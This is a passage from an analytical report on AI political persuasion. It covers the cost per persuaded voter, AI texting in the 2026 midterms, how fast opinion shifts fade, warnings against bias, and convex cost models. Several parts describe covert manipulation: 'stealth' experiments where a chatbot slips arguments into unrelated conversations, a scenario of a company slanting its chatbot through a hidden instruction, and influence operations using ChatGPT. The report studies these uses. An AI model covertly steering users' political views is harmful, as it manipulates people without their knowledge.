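| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Facebook or Instagram-style ad on Meta inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
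| Meta ad offering $1 to chat | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Recruitment through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

AI's lower cost here depends on treating the two methods differently. The researchers cut the ad's effect by 99% but didn't reduce the chatbot's, although they noticed that the Prolific participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they found through Meta. If the ad kept 14% of its effect, the experts' median, it would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. If the chatbot also kept only 14%, it would cost between $340 and $530. The newer models tested by Chen, Kalla and Le had a larger effect, raising support for in-state tuition by 20 points. If that effect fades at the same rate, AI's cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third.

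AI persuasion is harder to scale up than video advertising because people have to start typing to a chatbot, whereas an ad plays while they are watching something else. YouTube estimated that a month-long campaign could reach 42 million viewers, which would produce about 21,000 extra votes under the researchers' assumptions. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for 5,500 votes if all of them took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the ad offering $1, and 73 of them (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

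At that rate, an ad shown to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, more than the YouTube campaign won. But this estimate extrapolates from 73 people to half the adults in the country and assumes that the price per conversation would stay constant. The ads also came from a university, and people tend to respond more readily to universities than to other organizations that ask for their time.

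### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

During the 2026 midterm campaign, several groups tried to reach more voters by having AI text them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots to text voters, even though Parsi calls himself "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block new data centers that lack local support. Such systems work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and are sometimes used to try to change their minds.

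Few voters reply to campaign texts. In a Wisconsin court race, the group Defend Our Courts texted messages supporting the candidate Chris Taylor to more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that over 10,000 responded, or roughly 0.9%. CMOtech reports a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, which brought in 115 donations. Both response rates come from organizations with an interest in making the technology look good.

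In WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, a partner at the texting firm Vector Political gives a higher response rate of about 5-10%. But he also reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred texts. Both could be true if the firm texts each person several times, or if many replies never become conversations.

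Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites a campaign that reported replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Suppose each of them moved as far as people did after the overt conversation about UBI, which was 21 percentage points. Support in the whole target group would rise by

0.017 × 21 ≈ 0.36 percentage points

The true figure is probably much lower. A reply can be a single word, and only 10-20% of the people who answered that campaign stayed engaged for an hour or more. If those people alone moved by 21 points, the target group would shift by 0.04 to 0.07 points. In Wisconsin, 10,000 people moving by 21 points would amount to about 2,100 votes among the 1.1 million who got a text. Choosing a candidate also differs from judging an unfamiliar policy, and the presidential election experiments found much smaller effects on support for candidates.

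Low reply rates also affect whose opinions change. The people who reply to texts asking for a conversation are those with the time and interest to have one, so a shift of 0.36 points in the target group would mean a large change among the few who reply and none among everyone else.

The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 campaign ads made with AI by early September, up from 33 in May, and campaigns had spent just under $80 million on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). Tadepalli, citing a later release from the same group, puts the total at $187 million or more and says Republicans did about 90% of the spending. These figures are undercounts because, as the project's co-director Michael Franz explains in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the researchers catch obvious deepfakes but miss less visible uses of AI, which many states do not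 require campaigns to label.

The ad totals are poor evidence about conversational persuasion, though, because an ad with AI-generated pictures reaches people the same way as other ads and can't answer their objections.

### How often people ask chatbots about voting

Voters can also bring up politics with a chatbot themselves. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, included a request for advice on how to vote. About 0.002%, or five conversations, included requests that broke the company's election rules. That low figure is weak evidence about misuse in general, because a campaign or a foreign government can run an open model on its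 own computers.

Other counts from before the election are similar. On Velez and colleagues' platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterms. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* used a narrower definition of politics and found that about half a percent of American Claude conversations in April and May were political, the same share as home furnishing. Half of these political conversations ended in an explanation, and only 3% in advice or a recommendation.

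Political conversations with AI become more common as a vote approaches. In states that held primaries in May, the political share of conversations rose about 20% relative to states that voted later. The increase around the general election was much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American Claude conversations touched on politics on Election Day. More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September level.

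Most people asked Claude for information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests, they were much more likely to ask for help weighing the options or deciding. Voters know least about these contests, so they would put up little resistance to a slanted answer.

It is hard to tell how much election-related use has grown since the previous election. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024* summarizes Anthropic's finding that election-related activity made up just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote. That figure covers all of Anthropic's products, including those that businesses build on, so it is not directly comparable with the 2026 figures. Anthropic also reports that more people used Claude during the 2026 midterms than during any earlier US election.

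Campaigns have noticed that voters ask chatbots for information, and some are trying to influence the answers. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study that advised campaigns to publish clearer material on specific issues, since chatbots draw on party platforms and campaign websites. The study also found that chatbots frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. A campaign that changed the sources chatbots use could reach people who were already looking for information, without having to text them.

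### Covert influence operations

Evidence so far suggests that governments running secret propaganda campaigns have struggled to find an audience with AI, even though they have fewer scruples than most political parties. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, which covered five of them. None scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many had ChatGPT reply to their own posts, apparently because no one else was.

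That report is from 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. It also covers only operations that OpenAI caught, and an operation that blended in well enough to persuade people might also be harder to detect. Still, the main problem these operations had was that real people ignored them, and better writing would not have solved that.

Tadepalli's more recent example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts, uncovered by the Midas Project, that argued against US export controls and for letting Nvidia sell to China. He doubts they changed anyone's mind, but offers no measurement. Posts from unknown accounts are also a poor test of AI persuasion, which works best in long conversations, because hardly anyone has a long conversation with such accounts.

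### The dispute over real-world effects

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts the laboratory results but argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that, even with widespread AI use, most people will continue to consume little political news, and lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve. It also predicts that AI will matter more by making propaganda and surveillance easier for groups with few resources, and by letting governments build their preferred narratives into the models they control.

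Tadepalli concludes that persuading willing study participants does not translate into persuading people outside studies. He also argues that if AI messages had worked, the side that used them most should have done better in the election than its polls predicted. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This last argument is weak. AI texting could plausibly have moved a target group by a few tenths of a point at most, which would be undetectable given a polling error of four points. Late polls would also have picked up anyone AI had persuaded earlier in the campaign. And the argument is based on ad spending, while Parsi and Defend Our Courts, who used AI for actual conversations, were on the Democratic side. The same reasoning could credit the chatbots with the Democrats' good result, which would be just as unjustified.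 The missing swing is evidence against a very large effect, but few people who had seen the reply rates would have expected one.

Some uses of AI may also have gone unreported. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* warns that the most important ones in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. It notes that in 2016 the Trump campaign publicly dismissed data-driven campaigning while relying heavily on digital advertising. This precedent is a good reason to expect surprises about what campaigns did, though the methods they hid may have been ineffective.

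Small effects can still decide a close election. If 0.36% of all voters switched from one candidate to the other, the margin between the two would change by 0.72 percentage points. To achieve this, a campaign would have to text the entire electorate and get the most optimistic result, and its opponent could do the same. A company that controlled a popular chatbot would start with a much larger audience. Surveys suggest that half of American adults now use chatbots. If every chatbot ran the same hidden instruction, and it had the one-point effect that Velez and colleagues estimated, national support for a policy would rise by about half a point. No single company has that much control, and the true effect could be zero. Still, by reaching many more people, a method that hardly works on individuals could rival one that works well on the few who reply to a text.

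The sceptics' case depends most on attention staying scarce. Velez and colleagues, whose results support that case, say that opportunities for persuasion may grow as people rely on chatbots for more of their daily lives. They also expect the people who bring up politics to be the most engaged, and therefore the hardest to persuade. That seems right for a famous candidate or a familiar issue, but less likely for someone who asks Claude on Election Day about a judge they have never heard of. A commenter on the Free Systems analysis noted that people tend to ask about things they are unsure of, so an answer they sought out may move them more than one a researcher showed them. The eight-week experiment tested unsolicited remarks and finished more than a month before Election Day, so it doesn't show how far a slanted answer would move someone who asks about an unfamiliar judge that day.

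## How long changed opinions last, and how people learn to resist

A slanted AI answer on Election Day only has to work until the person votes. Changing public opinion over years is harder, because people tend to drift back toward their old views after a conversation ends. The long-run effect depends on how fast they drift back, how often the AI persuades them again, and whether experience with AI makes them harder to persuade.

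### How much of the effect remains

The first well-known follow-up suggested that changes in opinion could last. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published experiments in *Science* in which people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not risen again two months later. Later experiments have repeated the immediate effect, and Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials.

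Changes in views on political and social issues have faded faster:

| Study | Topic | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, side test | Social media | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, *Levers* study | British policy issues | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Chen, Kalla and colleagues | In-state tuition | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Velez and colleagues, side test | Social media | 9 weeks | 16% |
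| Hackenburg and colleagues, study of expert persuaders | British policy issues | 10 months (median) | 14% |

In the longest of these follow-ups, in September 2026, 2,782 people who had talked to an AI or a human persuader rated the same policies again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the AI's remaining effect is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original effect. Still, an effect that lasts for months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. When participants in the fundraising conversations received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave to charity.

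The side test may help explain why conspiracy beliefs might stay changed for longer. Before their experiment on universal basic income, Velez and colleagues paid users of their platform to discuss social media with the chatbot. It argued to a random half that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved views by 0.168 SD on a five-question index, and the difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later.

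Most of that shift came from two questions about harm. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 SD and was still about 0.10 SD lower eight weeks later. Support for banning under-16s from social media hardly changed. Perhaps new beliefs about facts last longer than new opinions about policy, though two questions in one unregistered test are weak evidence for that.

### What repeated persuasion could add up to

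A persuader can make up for fading by persuading people again. Suppose a fraction r of any shift survives from one period to the next, and each period adds a new push of size d. The shift is d after one push, d + rd after two, and d + rd + r²d after three. It keeps growing by smaller and smaller amounts toward a limit:

d + rd + r²d + … = d / (1 − r)

At that level, people lose exactly as much each period as the new push adds.

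In the side test, about 60% of the effect remained after three weeks. At a constant rate of decay, about 84.4% (the cube root of 0.6) would remain from one week to the next. If people received an equal push every week, the accumulated shift would level off at 1 / (1 − 0.844), or about 6.4 times the size of one push. It would get halfway to that level in about four weeks, and if the pushes stopped, half of it would fade in the same time.

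Suppose a chatbot in the split town gives each camp arguments for its own side, and each week's conversations move people 0.1 points. The camps would drift from 2 and 8 to about 1.36 and 8.64, and the SD would rise from 3 to 3.64. If the chatbot then became neutral, the SD would fall to about 3.3 after a month and keep falling toward 3. In this model, a persuader can keep the camps further apart only by continuing to persuade them.

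Velez and colleagues tracked the side test for nine weeks, which allows a rough check of the constant rate. They used a slightly different scaling here, so the first figure is 0.173 instead of 0.168.

| Weeks after first survey | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured effect (SD) | 0.173 | 0.101 | 0.062 | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.060 | 0.027 |
| Predicted at 84.4% a week (SD) | 0.173 | 0.104 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.045 | 0.038 |

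The predictions are close, but each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04, so many other patterns of decay would fit too.

### Why the simple model can mislead

Over longer periods, the effect doesn't seem to decay at a constant rate. In the *Levers* study, people kept about 39% of the effect after a month. At that rate, less than 0.01% would have remained after ten months. In the study of expert persuaders, 14% remained after ten months. That study also recruited British participants through Prolific and asked about British policy. The two studies used different AI models and issues, but a gap this large suggests that decay slows down.

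One way to fit both figures is to assume that 14% of each shift is permanent and the rest shrinks by about a quarter every week. A year of weekly pushes would then add up to nearly 11 times the effect of one push, compared with about five times if everything faded at the *Levers* rate. The total would also keep rising with each new push, because the permanent parts add up. Nobody knows whether any of the shift is permanent, since the follow-up ended at ten months. But if even a small part is, years of persuasion could change opinion much more than the early decay suggests.

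The pushes can't all stay the same size, though. Eleven pushes of 12.9 points would move someone about 140 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose instead that each conversation closes a fraction k of the distance that remains between the person and the chatbot's position. If the distance was G at the start, the shift levels off at

kG / (1 − r(1 − k))

With k at 0.2 and r at 0.844, someone who starts 60 points from the chatbot's position moves 12 points in the first conversation. If every later conversation also pushed them 12 points, they would end up 77 points from where they started, which is 17 points past the chatbot's position. If the pushes shrink instead, they level off 37 points from where they started, about three times the first push.

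Arguments may also become less effective with repetition. If AI persuades people mainly by telling them things they did not know, the tenth conversation on a topic has less to offer than the first. If each weekly attempt shifted opinion 10% less than the one before, the total shift would peak after seven or eight weeks at about three times the first week's shift. After six months of weekly attempts, the total would be smaller than the first week's shift alone.

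Finally, other people argue back. A rival who pushes the other way with strength e changes the limit to (d − e) / (1 − r), which is zero if the two sides are equally strong. The measured decay already includes some of this opposition, because participants went back to their usual news and friends between surveys. The share that survives therefore depends partly on people's surroundings, and could be lower in a heated campaign or higher if someone's friends already agree with the chatbot.

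### Experiments with repeated conversations

The best test of these models would be to have the same people talk to a persuasive AI every week, compare them with a control group, and keep surveying both groups after the conversations stopped. Each available study lacks part of this. The eight-week stealth experiment involved too few persuasive conversations per person, and Velez and colleagues dropped a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was so small.

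*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that comes closer. In Italy, 770 adults had four weekly conversations with the same AI model about one topic, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how much their opinion had changed and how firmly they held their original view. The paper doesn't report whether persuasion grew or shrank from week to week. Even a full analysis would have limits, because no comparison group went without AI conversations and the models were instructed to point out fallacies, not to argue for a set position. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so the data describe people unusually willing to keep talking.

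Studies of repeated advice suggest that people become more receptive to AI, at least over short periods. In *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants felt about 0.19 SD closer to it with each session, and rated it more competent and useful. Their willingness to take its advice rose by about 0.08 SD per session. By the end, they were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking friends or experts.

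Personalization had little to do with this. Closeness grew just as fast with a chatbot that had no information about participants as with one that had access to their earlier conversations or one that had their answers to a long questionnaire. People in both personalized groups were less willing to take advice after the first session, perhaps because the personalization felt intrusive. Relationship advice is also very different from political persuasion, where the chatbot may be arguing against something the person already believes.

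*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found a similar trend over a month in which an AI repeatedly helped people identify false news. People's agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5%, while their independent reasoning did not measurably improve. Agreeing more often with a helpful assistant can be sensible, but a company could later use that trust by changing the assistant's instructions, and users' good experiences would give them no reason to expect the change.

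### Warnings about bias and persuasion

Resistance seems to depend more on whether people suspect the AI of having an agenda than on how much they have used AI. Researchers have mostly studied this by warning people just before the conversation.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. The AI took the side opposite to each participant's view, or a random side for people near the middle. Before the conversation, some participants read a short paragraph explaining that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively.

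The warnings were only a few sentences long but substantially reduced the change in people's views, though the size of the reduction is uncertain. One estimate is 48%, with a margin of error from 37% to 60%. However, the warnings reduced the shift by about 2.1 points, and people without a warning moved 8.4 points on average, which implies a reduction of only about 25%. The two calculations probably differ because they weight the two experiments and their topics differently.

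In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the AI would argue. This worked no better than the general warning, so people may not need to know which side a chatbot will take to resist it. Average trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which could be chance.

Warning people that an AI has a partisan bias also makes it less persuasive, even when the AI is telling the truth. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, tried to talk them out of it in three rounds. Beforehand, a quarter of participants saw a blank screen, a quarter read that AI has biases which its developers try to correct, and half read that ChatGPT's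 training data favored the party they opposed. For half of that last group, the warning also included a photo of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the milder partisan warning and by 0.86 after the stronger one, which included a photo, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%.

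Those who saw the photo wrote more and argued back more, rather than simply ceasing to listen. They were also 0.20 SD less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so a warning could reduce both how far a chatbot moves people and how many it reaches in future. The effect was no larger among strong partisans than among others.

If a warning halves how much each conversation with an AI shifts a person's opinion, it also halves the total shift that repeated conversations eventually level off at. But in both studies people read the warning minutes before they talked to the AI, and neither study shows whether it would still work a month later. A notice that appears in every conversation might keep reminding people, or they might stop reading it.

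Uneven distrust can also change the distribution of opinion. Without a warning, Republicans in the experiment were more likely than Democrats to see ChatGPT as biased against their party. Suppose a chatbot argues for a policy to everyone in the split town and moves supporters by one point, but opponents think it is biased against them and move 28% less. Supporters go from 8 to 9 and opponents from 2 to 2.72, so the SD rises to 3.14 instead of staying at 3. Politicians who tell their own voters that a chatbot is biased may therefore protect them from persuasion but also widen the gap between the parties.

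### Labels and the reputation of AI outreach

Labeling a message as AI-written seems to reduce its persuasive effect much less than a warning does. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. The labels did not significantly change how persuasive the message was, regardless of the reader's party, age, education or experience with AI.

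*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, reports that people are often more skeptical of content labeled as AI-written, but that some experiments found little or no penalty. In one study it covers, people rated an adviser as less competent when they learned it was an AI, yet were just as willing to use the advice. A label may provoke less resistance because readers learn who wrote the message but not that the writer is trying to change their minds. Most of this research concerns written messages, so a label might work differently in a long conversation.

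Using AI may still damage a campaign's reputation. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in each of the United States and Britain to name an issue they cared about. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk to them. The description varied in whether a human or an AI chatbot would hold the conversation and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. The table shows how far each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

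| Outcome | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organization | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
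| Willingness to take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

People disliked AI outreach about as much as they disliked open attempts to persuade them, but using AI made no detectable difference to whether they would take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected AI to amplify people's dislike of persuasion. Instead, the two dislikes added up in the United States and partly overlapped in Britain, so a campaign there that already admits it wants to persuade may lose less by switching to AI.

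The participants were reacting to a description, and they may behave differently when they receive a real text. If they did avoid future contact, as they said they wanted to, later campaigns would get fewer replies. People who already considered AI risky were the most put off, and they would probably be the first to stop answering. If a campaign kept using AI, a growing share of its conversations would then be with people who are comfortable with it, and any change in opinion would be concentrated among them.

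## Why large shifts of opinion cost disproportionately more

Persuasion fades and audiences can stop responding, so anyone who wants to change public opinion has to keep paying for it. How far they try to move it depends on how quickly the cost rises with the size of the shift. If moving 10% of the public costs ten times as much as moving 1%, cheap AI would make very large shifts affordable. If it costs a hundred times as much, even a large fall in price would do much less to increase the shift a persuader can afford.

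### A cost that grows with the square of the shift

Kunievsky describes persuasion with a cost function c(x), the amount a persuader must spend to move a share x of the public from one side to the other. In this model, moving nobody costs nothing, and a shift costs the same in either direction. The cost is also convex, which means that each further person costs more than the last. The numerical examples use a simple convex cost,

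c(x) = kx²

where k sets how expensive persuasion is. As an invented example, let k be $1 million when x is in percentage points. Moving opinion one point then costs $1 million, two points $4 million, five points $25 million and ten points $100 million. The first point costs $1 million and the tenth costs $19 million.

Kunievsky defends convexity only by remarking that changing the minds of a small group is much easier than changing the views of a whole society. Kunievsky does not estimate k or test the shape of the curve.

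### Why the last people cost the most

Large shifts probably take disproportionately more effort, partly because a persuader can start with the people who are easiest to move. In the scattered town, ten people hold each position from 0 to 10, and those above 5 vote for the policy. Suppose one unit of effort moves one person one point. The ten people at 5 need one point each to reach 6, the ten at 4 need two, and so on.

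| Extra votes | Effort per person in the newest group | Total effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 2 | 30 |
| 30 | 3 | 60 |
| 40 | 4 | 100 |
| 50 | 5 | 150 |
| 60 | 6 | 210 |

Winning m groups of ten takes 5m² + 5m points in total, which grows roughly with the square of m. In the split town, all 55 opponents are at 2 and need four points each, so the last vote takes as much persuasion as the first. Each additional vote takes more persuasion than the one before only if some people are harder to win than others and the persuader can tell who they are. Someone who approached the scattered town in random order would need about the same number of points for each vote, on average.

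Starting with the easiest people also changes the distribution of opinion. If a persuader wins over the 20 people at 4 and 5, support in the scattered town rises from 50 to 70 of its 110 people, and the standard deviation (SD) stays at 3.16. But nobody is left at 4 or 5, so the remaining opponents are all at 3 or below.

The eight-week stealth experiment suggests that reaching new people similarly becomes harder over time. After five weeks, the chatbot had brought up universal basic income (UBI) with about a third of the 1,422 people in its group. Velez and colleagues report that by then it was reaching about 32 new people a week, which implies roughly 140 a week over the first three weeks. The people who often talked about money had probably heard the argument early, and the rest gave the chatbot few chances to bring it up.

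Campaigns can also run out of voters' attention. Research by Stanford marketing professor Wesley Hartmann suggests that an ad has its full effect after about three repetitions, so he expected extra spending in saturated battleground states to achieve little (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2012). The cheapest sources of AI conversations are limited too. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would exhaust Prolific after about 5,500 votes and would then have to pay more per vote, first on Meta and later on YouTube.

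Large campaigns also provoke replies. If a rival answers three of every four extra ads, a campaign must buy four ads to gain a lead of one, so each vote costs four times as much. If rivals reply at the same rate to campaigns of every size, the cost of every vote rises by the same factor, so replies don't make large shifts disproportionately expensive. But rivals seem likely to ignore small campaigns and answer big ones, which would make later votes cost more than the first.

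A company that slants its own chatbot faces a similar problem with its users. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from stealth conversations and generated new replies with an overtly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the stealth reply higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the overt reply brought up UBI. These are predicted preferences, but they suggest that a company would lose more goodwill as it pushed harder.

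### What campaign spending shows

Research on elections gives mixed support for the idea that large shifts of opinion cost disproportionately more. *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (Jacobson, 1978) found that challengers' spending affected the results of the 1972 and 1974 races far more than incumbents' spending did. Survey data on which candidates voters could recall supported the explanation that spending makes candidates better known, which helps incumbents less because voters already know them.

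The comparison is difficult because candidates spend more when they expect a close race. An incumbent in trouble may spend heavily and still do badly, which makes the spending look ineffective. Erikson and Palfrey tried to correct for this problem when they reexamined the surprisingly weak effects of incumbent spending found in earlier studies.

The best evidence against strong convexity comes from television. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) analyzed more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018. One of its methods compared neighboring counties in the same state that saw different numbers of ads because they belonged to different television markets. A candidate's vote share rose almost linearly with their lead in ads. Returns seemed to diminish only at very high volumes, and even there more ads nearly always won more votes. In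 The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, Sides says the team found no point of diminishing returns, though he suspects one exists.

However, these ads moved few votes. Going from an unusually large deficit in ads to an unusually large lead (six standard deviations) changed a presidential candidate's vote share by about half a point, and a candidate for governor's by about 1.35 points. Many curves look straight over such a small range, so the results are little help in estimating the cost of a ten-point shift.

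Sides and colleagues estimate that a vote costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. These prices count against a pure quadratic cost, under which the first few votes would be almost free. A cost with a straight part and a curved part, like the one in the scattered town, fits the evidence better. The pure quadratic is still useful because it shows what convexity does.

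### The largest shift worth buying

Suppose winning a decision is worth H to a persuader who cares only about that decision. They will pay for a shift only if kx² is no more than H, so the largest shift they will buy in one step is

D = √(H/k)

If H is $25 million and k is $1 million, D is five points. A persuader who needs half the public would spend $16 million to raise support from 46% to 50%. They would not raise it from 44% to 50%, because those six points would cost $36 million, which is more than H.

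If persuasion becomes a hundred times cheaper, k falls to $10,000 and D rises from 5 points to 50, only a tenfold increase. The cost of the four-point shift, which was already worth buying, falls from $16 million to $160,000. So under this cost function, cheaper technology extends a persuader's reach proportionally less than it lowers the price of shifts they could already afford.

A more modest example comes from Chen and colleagues, who estimate that AI costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for a video ad. If k fell in the same proportion, D would grow by between 16% and 44%, from 5 points to between 5.8 and 7.2. The six-point shift would be worth buying at $48 per voter but not at $74. This calculation favors AI, because D would shrink if both laboratory effects were discounted equally.

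### The savings from moving gradually

A persuader can save money by splitting a shift into n equal steps. Each step costs k(x/n)², so the total is

n × k(x/n)² = kx²/n

Shifting opinion by five points costs $25 million in one step, $5 million in five steps and $2.5 million in ten. Taken literally, these figures imply that a persuader could shift opinion at almost no cost by spreading the change over enough steps.

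Whether spreading the effort out over time lowers the cost depends on why the cost is convex. It helps if people tire of repeated ads, because their attention recovers between them, or if rivals respond only to big campaigns. It doesn't help if some people are simply harder to persuade. In the scattered town, a persuader who has won over everyone at 5 still has to move each person at 4 by two points, however long the persuader waits.

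The saving is also limited because shifts in opinion fade between pushes. In the social media side test, about 84.4% of a shift remained after a week. The table shows the total cost of equal weekly pushes that bring the shift to five points just after the last push.

| Weekly pushes | Total cost if nothing fades ($ million) | Total cost if 84.4% survives each week ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
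| 2 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 3.6 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 1.3 | 13.0 |

When persuasion fades, the cheapest campaign lasts about seven weeks, because a longer one spends money on early pushes that mostly wear off by the end. The persuader can save slightly more by starting gently and pushing harder toward the deadline, but the total cost can't fall below kx²(1 − r²), or $7.2 million here, where r is the share of the effect that survives each period. If the steps were ten months apart and only 14% of the effect survived between them, as in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, splitting the shift would save at most 2%.

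### The cost of holding opinion in place

Once opinion has moved by x, it drifts back to rx by the next period. To keep it in place, the persuader has to make up the lost (1 − r)x every time, at a cost of

k((1 − r)x)²

If 84.4% of a shift remains after each week, a five-point shift loses 0.78 points a week, and replacing them costs about $608,000. Over a year that comes to $32 million, more than the $25 million needed to move opinion five points in a single step. A persuader who stopped for ten months, until only 14% of the shift remained, would have to spend $18.5 million to win back 4.3 points.

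The cost therefore depends on whether a persuader needs support all the time or only on certain days. Holding a five-point shift for two years would cost about $63 million, while a seven-week campaign before a vote would cost $8.8 million. Someone who only needed to win elections would let opinion drift back after each one, so surveys taken between campaigns would show little lasting change.

If part of each shift is permanent, as the slow decay in the ten-month follow-up might suggest, holding opinion in place becomes cheaper over time. The distance that a given weekly budget can maintain again grows only with the square root of the fall in k. If persuasion became a hundred times cheaper, the same budget could hold opinion ten times as far from where it would otherwise settle.

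### How much depends on the shape of the curve

The next table compares four cost functions. In all four, a five-point shift costs $25 million. The third column leaves out fading, and the last uses the weekly rate of 84.4%.

| Cost of moving x points ($ million) | D after a hundredfold fall in cost (points) | Cost of five points in ten steps ($ million) | Weekly cost of holding five points ($ million) |
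|---|---|---|---|
| 5x (a straight line) | the whole public | 25 | 3.9 |
| 2.5x + 0.5x² | 68 | 13.8 | 2.3 |
| x² | 50 | 2.5 | 0.61 |
| 0.2x³ | 23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

If costs are closer to proportional to the size of the shift, as the television evidence suggests for small shifts, cheaper AI increases the shift a persuader can afford by more than the square-root relationship implies. But in that case, moving opinion gradually saves less, and holding it in place costs several times more.

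### Fixed costs and cheap copies

A persuasive AI system is expensive to build, but each further conversation costs very little. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained a reward model for the *Levers* study that they could then use with both small and large language models. Chen and colleagues estimate that computing accounts for only about 2% of the cost of a paid conversation on Meta. Computing costs roughly the same for the millionth conversation as for the first, so if the cost of AI persuasion is convex, the cause is the difficulty of getting people's attention and changing their minds.

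With a fixed cost F, the largest shift worth buying, D, becomes √((H − F)/k). If F is $9 million in the running example, D falls from five points to four. The average cost per point is $10 million for a one-point shift, $6 million for three points and $6.8 million for five, so an expensive system is poorly suited to very small campaigns. If a persuader used the same system on ten issues, each would have to cover only $0.9 million of the fixed cost, and D would rise to 4.9 points. Fixed costs therefore favor companies and governments with many uses for a persuasive system, unless someone releases a good one for free.

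The setup cost F doesn't change the savings from gradual change or the cost of holding opinion in place, because the persuader pays it only once. If each step had its own setup cost of $100,000 and opinion didn't fade, the cheapest way to move opinion five points would be in about 16 steps, for $3.2 million in total.

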